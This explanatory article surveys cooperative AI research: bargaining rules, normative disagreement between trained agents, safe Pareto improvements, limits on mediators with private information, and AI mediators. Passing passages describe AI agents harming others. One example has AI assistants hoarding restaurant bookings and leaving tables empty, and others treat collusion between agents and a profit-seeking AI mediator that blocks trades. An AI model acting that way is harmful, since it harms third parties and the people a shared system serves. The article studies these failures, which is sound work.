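# Cooperative AI systems that find positive-sum outcomes for parties in a shared information environment

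## What is a positive-sum outcome, and why do parties miss it?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on systems that help people, organisations and machines with different aims reach results that suit all of them. Such a system might mediate a dispute, draft a statement for a divided group, rank the posts on a platform or book meetings for people whose diaries clash. The aim is a positive-sum outcome, which gives the parties more in total than they would have without it. Where the parties are free to refuse, each must also end up better off, because a party who expects to lose has no reason to agree.

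Positive-sum outcomes require some overlap of interests. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a teaching unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, distinguishes settings where all parties want the same thing, settings where one party's gain is always the others' loss, and mixed-motive settings, where interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Nearly all human dealings are mixed-motive. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point by counting the possible games in which two players have two options each and each player ranks the four possible results. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

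### A refund and a review

A buyer on an online marketplace wants a refund and has posted a bad review. The seller wants to keep the money and have the review removed. Each party divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much they care about them. The buyer gives 70 to the refund and 30 to the review, while the seller gives 30 to the refund and 70 to the review. A party who gets half of what they want on an issue earns half the points they gave it.

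Suppose the seller refunds a share *r* of the price and the buyer withdraws the review to a degree *q*, where both are between 0 and 1. The buyer then gets 70*r* + 30(1 − *q*), and the seller gets 30(1 − *r*) + 70*q*.

| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: no refund, review stays up | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Half a refund, review toned down | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Full refund, review comes down | 70 | 70 | 140 |
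| Full refund, review stays up | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No refund, review comes down | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Splitting both issues evenly looks fair and gives each side 50, but trading one issue for the other gives each side 70. Moving from the split to the trade is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. No further Pareto improvement is possible from the trade, so it lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of all outcomes that can't be improved in this way. An outcome on the frontier can still be unfair, since the frontier also includes the deal that gives the buyer 100 and the seller nothing.

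The deals each party will accept depend on its disagreement point, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. Here, without an agreement, the seller would keep the money and the buyer would leave the review up, and each would get 30 points. Both would therefore accept the split or the trade. The seller would refuse a full refund with the review still up, and the buyer would refuse to withdraw the review for nothing. A deal's joint gains are the total points it gives the parties above their disagreement points, which is 40 for the split and 80 for the trade.

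A change in the disagreement point can rule out one deal but not another. Suppose the buyer has an even chance of recovering the money through the card company, at no cost. Having no deal is then worth an average of 65 to the buyer and 15 to the seller. The buyer rejects the split, which is worth only 50, but both parties still do better with the trade than with no deal.

The example simplifies a dispute from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a study with 4,061 participants. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived; the seller insists that the listing was clear and sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and either may want an apology. Participants chose their own weights by dividing 100 points among these issues. As in the formulas above, a settlement's score was the sum of each weight multiplied by the level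 achieved. The bonus was $3 for a perfect result and a flat $0.70 for an impasse, so a deal worth less than about 23 points paid less than no deal.

Hale and colleagues also measure how much room a dispute leaves for trades. Their "integrative potential" is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights, so it is 0 when the parties have the same priorities and 1 when they care about entirely different things. For weights of 70 and 30 against 30 and 70, it is about 0.28. Although that is fairly low, a trade is still worth 40 points more than the split.

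### When the total rises and someone still loses

A full refund that leaves the review standing raises the total from 60 points under no deal to 100, but only the buyer gains, because the seller drops from 30 to zero. If points convert into money, the buyer could make a side payment worth 35 points. That would leave the buyer with 65 and the seller with 35, both better off than with no deal.

Economists have argued over this gap since the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that the Pareto principle supports only changes that hurt nobody, so it can't settle most questions of public policy. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the gainers *could* compensate the losers. One objection is that this test adds nothing when the gainers do pay, because everyone is then better off and the change already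 satisfies the Pareto principle. When they don't pay, the losers remain worse off, and the test tends to favour the rich, who can offer more money for whatever they want. Adding one person's points to another's also assumes a common scale, which the Pareto principle does not need.

The gap also appears with realistic weights. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, ran the jersey dispute again and report average priorities. Buyers put 57 points on the refund and only 14 on keeping their review up. Sellers put 39 on avoiding the refund, 30 on getting the buyer's review removed, 16 on keeping their own review up and 15 on receiving an apology. Leaving everything as it stands is worth 14 to this average buyer and about 55 to the average seller. A refund in exchange for the buyer's review lifts the buyer to 57 but lowers the seller to 46. The total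 has risen by half and the seller should still say no. If the buyer adds an apology, which the scoring lets the buyer give at no cost, the seller reaches 61 and the deal suits both. (Individual sellers varied a good deal around these averages.)

### Four obstacles

In that experiment, walking away earned no bonus, so almost any settlement would have paid the human seller more. Yet 32 of the 59 disputes without a mediator ended with one side walking out. GPT-4o played the buyer, and people may behave differently with each other, since only about one in five of the original KODIS disputes ended in impasse. Parties miss better outcomes for four main reasons: they do not know one exists, they hide what they want, they disagree about which one to take, or they do not trust each other to carry it out.

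Parties often miss a better outcome because they misjudge what the other side wants. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie) reports that most negotiators begin by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Suppose the buyer assumes that the seller, too, puts 70 points on the money and 30 on the review. Every possible deal would then total 100 points, so splitting the difference would look as good as any other deal, and the buyer would not see that the true maximum is 140. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie) found that many people drop the assumption as they talk, and that those who keep underestimating the room for joint gain do worse. The error is common. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments in which people settled for terms that were worse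 for both sides than another readily available solution. Some did so even after realising that their interests were compatible, which suggests that pointing out the better deal will not always be enough.

Hiding one's wishes, by contrast, can be sensible. If the seller admits that the review matters most and that having no deal is worth only 30 to them, the buyer can demand a full refund and offer to withdraw a bit less than half of the review. That leaves the seller barely above 30 and the buyer with about 87. A careful seller therefore plays down how much the review matters, a careful buyer does the same with the refund, and they appear to have nothing to swap even though a swap would benefit both. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists private information of this sort among the main causes of conflict between AI agents. It defines conflict broadly,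 as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that lies off the Pareto frontier, so even an amicable fifty-fifty split of the refund and the review counts as a conflict.

Parties who know all the options can still disagree about which to take. A full refund with three quarters of the review withdrawn gives the buyer 77.5 and the seller 52.5. Three quarters of the refund with the whole review withdrawn gives the buyer 52.5 and the seller 77.5. Both deals beat no deal and lie on the frontier, so the parties need a rule for choosing between them, and they may disagree about the rule too. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem through a game in which two players must pick the same concert. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1; if both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each; if they choose differently, neither gets anything.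 Each matching choice is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. One player may reasonably favour Bach for its higher total and the other Stravinsky for its equality, but if each acts on that preference, both get nothing.

Once the buyer and seller agree to trade a refund for the review's removal, one of them has to act first. If the seller sends the refund first, the buyer can leave the review up and get 100 instead of 70. If the buyer removes the review first, the seller can keep the money and also get 100. Each side earns more by holding back whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium, neither acts and both stay at 30. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. With these payoffs, it is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Knowledge and goodwill during bargaining do not remove the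 dilemma, because the temptation to hold back arises after the parties agree.

A mediator, in the everyday sense, is a third party that helps others reach agreement without imposing one. Game theorists also use the word for a trusted third party that players may allow to choose their actions for them. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, includes a mediator of this type, whose actions depend on how many players have delegated to it. In the marketplace dispute, such a mediator could release the refund and delete the review if both parties delegated to it, and do neither if only one did, so delegating would not leave either party worse off.

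### What shared information changes

The buyer and the seller are also in a shared information environment, a setting where the parties see, add to or are influenced by a common body of information. What one party reveals there changes what the others know, and therefore what they do.

In a negotiation, the shared information is the conversation itself and whatever the parties can look up about each other. Hale and colleagues gave their buyers and sellers different versions of the purchase so that they would argue about the facts. In one printed exchange, the seller brings up the buyer's earlier trouble with another shop, which is still visible, as evidence that the buyer invents complaints, and this makes a new agreement harder.

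On a social media platform, the shared information consists of posts and people's reactions to them. The platform ranks new posts partly by those reactions, so one group's clicks affect what another group sees. Writers also adjust what they post based on what gets attention.

A booking system carries less information, but its users can still make it less useful to each other. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, which is convenient for its user, who can decide later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant does this, the system shows every restaurant as full while tables stand empty, and people who book only a table they mean to use can't get one. The result is again a social dilemma, even though the users never communicate with each other.

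Shared information also raises the question of who counts as a party, because an outcome can be positive-sum for everyone who agrees to it and still harm others. The refund-for-review trade gives the buyer and the seller 70 each, but if the review was accurate, later customers lose a warning. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that groups can use skill at cooperation to exclude others, and Hammond and colleagues treat collusion (cooperation where society wants competition) as a failure in its own right.

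### Where the field came from

Researchers had worked on negotiation and groups of interacting programs for decades before cooperative AI had a name. Dafoe and colleagues wrote their cooperative AI agenda for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They complained that AI's famous successes, in chess, Go and poker, came from games of pure conflict. In support, they counted citations and found that 10 to 15 per cent of the references on multi-agent topics in machine-learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. In a May 2021 commentary in *Nature*, Dafoe, Larson and four co-authors argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The Cooperative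 AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the funder Macroscopic Ventures.

Most work on AI alignment is about making a system do what its user or developer intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, in which one principal's wishes take priority. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, in which several principals' wishes count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. If the buyer's assistant tries only to increase the buyer's points, and the seller's assistant only the seller's, both may hold back, and each side then gets 30 points.

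According to the foundation's teaching unit, nothing forces an AI agent to be selfish, but customers will pay for agents that bargain well and resist exploitation. Developers therefore have a commercial reason not to build agents that are generous to everyone, and that reason grows stronger as more agents meet counterparts that serve somebody else. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, from June 2026, describes such encounters as only beginning, since most groups of agents still work for a single principal.

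## Which of the outcomes that benefit everyone should a system choose?

Most mixed-motive situations have several outcomes that leave every party better off, and the parties rank them differently. Suppose a system can propose one of three deals to Mia and Tom. Compared with no deal, deal A gives Mia 10 more points and Tom 2, deal B gives them 7 and 4, and deal C gives them 5 each. Both gain from any of the deals, but switching from one deal to another always hurts one of them, so the system can't choose between the deals by looking for Pareto improvements.

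The system needs a further rule to choose among these deals. The utilitarian rule picks A, which has the largest sum of gains. The egalitarian rule picks C, where the smaller of the two gains is largest. The Nash bargaining solution picks B, which has the largest product of gains.

| Deal | Mia | Tom | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
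| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| A, Tom's points tripled | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 | 6 |
| B, Tom's points tripled | 7 | 12 | 19 | 84 | 7 |
| C, Tom's points tripled | 5 | 15 | 20 | 75 | 5 |

The last three rows show the same deals with Tom's gains measured in units a third the size. The utilitarian rule now picks C instead of A, and the egalitarian rule picks B instead of C. Only the product rule's choice is unchanged.

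### Whose points are bigger?

Tripling Tom's numbers changed nothing about Tom. A system can learn from his choices which deal he prefers, and even how much risk he would take to get it, but he would make the same choices on either scale. The system therefore can't learn by watching him whether one of his points matters as much as one of Mia's, and the utilitarian and egalitarian rules both depend on that comparison.

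One practical answer is to give everyone the same budget, as Hale and colleagues did when they had buyers and sellers each divide 100 points. This sets a common scale by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake, so a buyer who needs the refund for rent counts the same as a seller who would barely notice the money.

The product rule avoids the comparison, because tripling Tom's gains triples every product and doesn't change their order. But if Tom does have three times as much at stake, many people would want the choice to reflect that, and the product rule can't.

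### Nash's axioms and the objections to them

Nash derived his rule in 1950 from four requirements, or axioms:

- The chosen deal lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Swapping the parties' names makes no difference.
- Changing the units or the zero point of one party's scale makes no difference.
- Removing a deal that the rule did not choose makes no difference. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

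If the parties may also draw lots between deals, only the product rule satisfies all four axioms. (Deal B wins here with or without lots.) Stastny and colleagues compare the rules in an appendix and note that the first two axioms are relatively uncontroversial. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy every axiom except the one about scales.

A well-known objection to Nash's rule is that a party can lose when its options improve. If Tom's gain from deal A rises from 2 to 3 and nothing else changes, the product for A rises to 30, which beats B's 28. The rule then switches from B to A, and Tom gets 3 instead of 4.

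Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975 that avoids this. Under their rule, both parties should get the same percentage of the most they could each gain from any available deal. In the original example, that maximum is 10 for Mia and 5 for Tom. Deal A gives them 100 and 40 per cent, B gives 70 and 80, and C gives 50 and 100. No deal makes the percentages equal, so a natural version of the rule picks the deal whose lower percentage is highest, which is B. Raising Tom's gain from A to 3 raises his percentage under A only to 60, so the rule still picks B and Tom still gets 4.

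However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates the fourth axiom. Suppose Tom's gain from A is still 3, and deal C, which the rule had not chosen, is removed. The most Tom can now get is 4, so his 3 points from A count as 75 per cent. The lower of the two parties' percentages is then 75 for A and 70 for B, so the rule switches to A. No rule can satisfy all of Nash's axioms and also guarantee that better options never hurt anyone, so a designer has to decide which property to give up.

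### The advantage of being able to walk away

The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all measure gains from the disagreement point, so they favour whoever has less to lose from having no deal. In the dispute over the refund and the review, if no deal is worth 30 to each side, the Nash product rule selects the full trade, which is worth 70 to each. If the buyer might get the money back through the card company, no deal could instead be worth 65 to the buyer and 15 to the seller. With those values, the rule selects a full refund with only about 69 per cent of the review withdrawn. This outcome is worth 79 to the buyer and 48 to the seller, although the buyer has offered nothing new and would still have accepted the full trade.

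A supporter of Nash's rule can reply that parties will refuse a proposal that does not respect their real alternatives. This justifies giving each party at least its disagreement value, but it does not explain why a party with a better alternative should also get more of the joint gains.

Threats make the problem worse, because a party can use them to lower the other side's disagreement point. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses a threat that, if carried out, would make the target lose *T* and the threatener lose *C*. If the threat has credibility α, between 0 and 1, the parties bargain as if the target would lose α*T* and the threatener α*C* without a deal. The deal that maximises the product of their gains then has the target transfer α(*T* − *C*)/2 to the threatener. With α = 0.5, *T* = 10 and *C* = 2, the threatener would receive 2 points. An AI mediator that applied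 the product rule mechanically would recommend that transfer. Its designers therefore have to decide which no-deal outcome to use as the disagreement point, and the paper acknowledges that the right choice is debatable.

### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Suppose Mia's AI agent follows the utilitarian rule and Tom's follows the egalitarian rule. Mia's agent insists on deal A and Tom's insists on deal C, so they may end up with no deal, even though either deal would have been better for both. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar clash between Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and notes that it can happen even when all parties know each other's payoffs.

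Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. In their concert game, the utilitarian rule selects Bach, which gives one player 4 and the other 1, and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, which gives each player 2. Nash's rule selects between the two concerts with a coin toss that both players can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

Many situations are easier than this. If the two players' payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach, and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a fair coin toss between them would satisfy every impartial rule. Impartiality also rules out some demands. Given a choice between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, no impartial rule selects the second pair, even though the second player would prefer it. Normative disagreement arises when the players' positions in the game differ and more than one reasonable rule remains.

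The researchers used four games to test whether trained agents would run into the problem. Two of them, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid, earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, and lose 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour.

The other two games, the concert game played repeatedly and a new version of the Coin Game, offered competing ways to cooperate. The new Coin Game has shared coins, which both players must step on together, and private coins, which only the player of the right colour can take. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total payoff but favours one player. A rule that penalises inequality lets the other player take a private coin from time to time.

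The agents learned by one of two methods. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent considers how its changes will affect what the other learns. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an agent learns one strategy that maximises a chosen measure of joint welfare and a punishing strategy that it switches to when it detects cheating. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, as might happen when two companies' negotiating systems meet.

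In the two social dilemmas, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together when both followed the same fairness rule, and much worse when their rules differed. Some of this loss came from punishment, because tit-for-tat agents in the new Coin Game treated some of their partners' moves as cheating when the partners were only following another impartial rule.

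Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy as a remedy, which can follow different fairness rules in different circumstances. They give the tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable rules. The agent starts with one and watches its partner. If the partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only behaviour that looks like real cheating. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common.

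The results for the new Coin Game are more uneven. Scores range from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best result under at least one of the two rules.

| Pairing in the new Coin Game | Score |
|---|---|
| Player 1 maximises the total, player 2 penalises inequality | 0.12 |
| Player 1 penalises inequality, player 2 maximises the total | 0.92 |
| Player 1 accepts both rules, player 2 penalises inequality | 0.91 |
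| Player 1 maximises the total, player 2 accepts both rules | 0.69 |

Different rules caused a breakdown in only one of the two arrangements, probably because the agents clash when the favoured player wants to keep its whole advantage and the other wants compensation. With the rules swapped, the favoured player is willing to give up something that the other does not insist on. Where the agents clashed, making either one flexible recovered most of the loss.

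In these small simulations, each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of rules and the switching procedure themselves. They also discarded some training runs in which the agents had not learned the intended behaviour. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it would happen between commercial agents.

Flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit. In the concert game, a player who prefers Bach but will accept Stravinsky always ends up at Stravinsky with a partner who refuses anything else, and gets 2 instead of 4. Each side therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, but if both do, they get nothing.

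Stastny and colleagues show that no design removes this trade-off completely. Suppose one agent's strategy belongs to a Bach equilibrium and its partner's belongs to a Stravinsky equilibrium. The agent that wants Bach can't average more than 2 against this partner. If it could, it would gain by abandoning the Stravinsky equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the partner can't average more than 1. An agent that cooperates better than this with partners who follow other rules has to give up its equilibrium strategy, and some other agent can then exploit it.

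### Improving the outcome without agreeing on fairness

Parties may also disagree about what would happen without a deal. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each driver expects to win, neither will see a coin toss over who swerves as an improvement. The Nash bargaining solution can't help until they agree on the disagreement point, which is the outcome they would get without a deal.

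In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose a way to improve outcomes without the parties having to agree on which outcome is fair or estimate how likely each one is. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties' representatives play that leaves no party worse off, however the representatives would have played without it.

In their example, two countries want the same stretch of desert, and each sends a representative who can demand it or yield. The representatives bring armies, so if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

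| | Other country demands | Other country yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but bargain as if a clash of demands still gave each side a payoff of -3. The representatives then face the same choices with the same apparent payoffs, so they should behave as before. But when they would have started a war, they now have only an unarmed dispute, which is worth 1 to each country. Every other result stays the same, so the countries can tell that the change is safe without knowing how often their representatives would demand the desert. If each did so a quarter of the time, for instance, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.

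The representatives need to pretend that an unarmed clash is harmful. If they treated it as harmless, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. This would be worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2 because the other side yielded.

### What the method assumes

Each country must be able to bind its representative and read the other's instructions. Otherwise one could send an army after the other had agreed not to. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, each country tells its representative to play the unarmed version if the other country's instructions match, and to make an armed demand otherwise. Under mild conditions, neither country can then gain by changing only its own instructions.

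The argument also assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options does not change how they play. It further assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way, whatever the options are called. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that people often respond to names and context, but they argue that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, so this last assumption applies only to games without such context.

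Requiring safety can also rule out good deals. Suppose the representatives would reach payoffs of 4 and 0 half the time, and 0 and 4 the other half, so that each side averages 2. Guaranteeing each side 3 would raise both averages, but it is not a safe improvement because whichever side would have received 4 now gets 3.

Some games have several safe improvements, and the parties may prefer different ones, which brings back the problem of choosing between A, B and C. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a party can accept whichever improvement the other side wants, since in cases like the desert every good candidate avoids the war. The benefits can still be uneven. In one version of Chicken that Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse, the best safe improvement cuts the first driver's loss in a crash from 9 to 6 but never makes the second driver better off.

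That improvement relies on payments between the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested payments on random two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Payments made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. But they also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because money lets one player take a larger share of the gains.

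### Why parties might still refuse

The most serious criticism is that making conflict less harmful may encourage parties to demand more. Once the armies stay at home, a country does better with a representative who always demands the desert, getting 2 instead of 1 if the other side yields and 1 instead of 0 if it also demands. The instructions may be safe for the representatives the countries already have, but a country that expects to use the instructions can choose a more aggressive representative beforehand.

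The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems, discusses this danger in its 2026 research agenda. It suggests that parties might join a safe improvement only if they can check that the other side is making the same demands it would have made had they refused. A stricter test is whether the other side would have made the same demands if it had known in advance that they would refuse. The group has not settled which test is needed.

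In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study renegotiation, in which programs bargain as usual and switch to a better outcome only if they would otherwise end in conflict. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they found conditions under which each party would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. These conditions are demanding, because the parties must commit at the same time, be able to check exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and not expect anyone who stays out to bargain harder against those who join.

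Oesterheld himself has raised another objection, which the group's agenda summarises. A safe improvement is better for the parties than their default way of playing, but they may have other options. A country might prefer to announce that it will demand the desert whatever happens, and hope that the other side backs down. The unarmed version could be better than the default without being better than making that announcement.

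## Can an AI mediator find a deal when the parties hide what they want?

A buyer and a seller who hide their priorities from each other might still tell them to a mediator. If both were honest, an AI mediator could search every possible deal and propose one on the Pareto frontier. But what each party says affects the proposal, so each has a reason to mislead the mediator too. Economists worked out in the 1980s how much the parties can lose when they do this, and the result applies to both human and AI mediators.

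### A limit on every mediator

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the simplest kind of trade, in which one person owns an object that another may want to buy. The buyer's value is the most they would pay, and the seller's cost is the least they would accept. Each knows their own figure and treats the other's as a random draw. Ideally, a bargaining procedure would meet four requirements:

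- The object changes hands whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost, and never when it is lower.
- Each party does best by being honest, as long as the other is honest too.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever their own figure is.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money to it.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure meets all four. Their proof assumes that the two draws are independent, that every figure within each party's range is possible, and that the ranges overlap, so a worthwhile trade is not certain. It also assumes that the parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

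The theorem covers haggling, sealed offers and any mediator, however clever, because of an argument called the revelation principle. For any procedure and the strategies the parties would settle on, there could be a program that asks each party for their figure in confidence, works out what they would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to this program, they could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if their figure were different, so they would not have settled on that strategy. Every procedure therefore has the same results as some program to which both parties tell the truth, so it is enough to prove the theorem for such programs.

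Suppose the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A mediator who knew both figures would arrange a trade half the time, with an average gain of 1/3 per trade, for an expected gain of 1/6. When the figures are private, the best workable procedure arranges a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. This happens in 9/32 of cases, with an average gain of 1/2 per trade, for an expected gain of 9/64. The parties miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 per cent of the possible gain, because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

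| Procedure | When the parties trade | Expected gain | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator knows both figures | Value exceeds cost | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure with private figures | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Cost is below 1/2 and value above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises their own profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

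A simple game achieves the 84 per cent. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If costs and values range from $0 to $100, then in equilibrium the seller asks for two-thirds of their cost plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of their value plus $8.33. A seller with a cost of $40 therefore asks for $51.67, and a buyer with a value of $60 offers $48.33. They don't trade, and they miss a gain of $20. Neither has made a mistake, because someone who named a more honest price would trade more often but on worse terms, and would do worse on average.

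A mediator could encourage honesty by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Each party's statement would then affect whether they traded but not the price they got, so neither could gain by lying. But the seller would receive more than the buyer paid, and the mediator would have to cover the difference. The difference averages 1/6, as much as the entire gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

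The mediator could also name a fixed price and let the parties trade if both accept it. Neither party then gains by lying or needs to guess the other's figure. In *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, Kang and Vondrák (2019) prove that when both figures come from the same distribution, the best fixed price is the distribution's mean, which always secures at least half of the maximum gain. In the example, this price secures 75 per cent. The best procedure adds only about nine percentage points, and that procedure works only if the parties have correct beliefs about each other.

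The last row of the table shows why it matters who runs the mediator. The broker in that row controls the only way to trade and keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. It earns the most by blocking every trade with a gain of less than 1/2, and it takes half of the total gain from the remaining trades. A company that charged for its AI mediator this way would have the same incentive to block trades.

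### What softens the limit

The theorem no longer holds if the parties know enough about each other. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above $60 and the seller's cost is below $40, a price of $50 always works. Even if the ranges overlap, every worthwhile trade can still happen when only a few values and costs are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade.

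Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if how much money they have affects their choices strongly enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough.

Whether adding a second item to a negotiation helps depends on who owns the items and whether they are worth more together. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, analyse two people who bargain over two assets and can also pay each other. If each owns one asset and the two are worth more together, fully efficient trade can be possible, because either person may want to complete the pair more than the other wants to keep a single asset. If one person owns both, efficient trade is impossible when the assets are worth more together, but can be possible when they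 are substitutes, because the owner may be glad to part with one.

Having many separate issues helps more reliably. Figueroa and Skreta cite earlier work showing that the loss nearly disappears when a procedure links a large number of independent decisions. The mediator can limit how many issues each party may call important, so that a party who exaggerates on one issue can claim less on another. The mediator can do the same over time when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. If it handles a hundred disputes between the same shop and courier, it can notice whether the courier has called every one vital.

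Evidence prevents some lies, but a party can still withhold it. A buyer can prove what they paid with a receipt or bank record, but the mediator may not know that the record exists. *Mediated Disclosure* (2026) examines a setting in which one informed party can send proof to a mediator, who then advises a decision-maker. Even if every fact is provable, the informed party sometimes gains by withholding proof, and the mediator then can't achieve everything it could if it saw the evidence directly. These cases arise when what the party wants depends on the facts. The result covers only one informed party, so it does not directly show how much two traders would lose.

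A more capable AI does not remove the limit. The loss comes from the parties' incentives, and the theorem holds even for a mediator of unlimited intelligence. An AI might learn the seller's cost from purchase records instead of asking, and then the cost would no longer be private. But a seller who expected this would have a reason to withhold the records or choose another mediator.

Skilled AI bargainers also miss some deals when they negotiate directly with each other. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, each with a private limit on the price it could accept. The best performer opened far from its limit, then made measured concessions, which won it the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals. Even the strongest models left some gains unrealised,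 and the authors cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem as context.

### Misleading a mediator about priorities

The theorem does not directly cover the dispute over a refund and a bad review, because the parties can trade one issue against the other. But they can still gain by lying. Suppose a mediator asks each party for their priorities and applies Nash's product rule. If both report their weights honestly (70 and 30 for the buyer, 30 and 70 for the seller), the mediator recommends the full trade, and each gets 70.

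If the buyer claims to care equally about the two issues, the mediator overestimates how much the buyer loses by giving up the review, so it recommends a full refund with only about 71 per cent of the review withdrawn. Measured by their true priorities, this deal is worth about 79 to the buyer and 50 to the seller. The seller can gain by making the same claim. But if both make it, every deal seems to take from one side exactly what it gives the other, so the mediator finds no deal that benefits both, and each stays at 30.

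| Buyer's and seller's true points | Seller is honest | Seller claims 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is honest** | 70, 70 | 50, 79 |
| **Buyer claims 50–50** | 79, 50 | 30, 30 |

This is another game of Chicken, since each party wants to be the only one who lies. Smaller lies can be harmless. If each party claims a 60/40 split in favour of the issue it really cares about more, the mediator still recommends the full trade. The danger is that neither party knows how much the other is exaggerating, or how much exaggeration would prevent the trade.

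### What a mediator does

Mediators usually begin by trying to learn what each side wants. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professionals with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Thirteen described using a caucus, a private conversation with one side, where people can say things they would not admit in front of someone they distrust. Dyspute.ai's AI mediator, Adri, also starts by talking to each party in a separate chat. It asks what happened, which documents matter and what a resolution would look like, according to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*.

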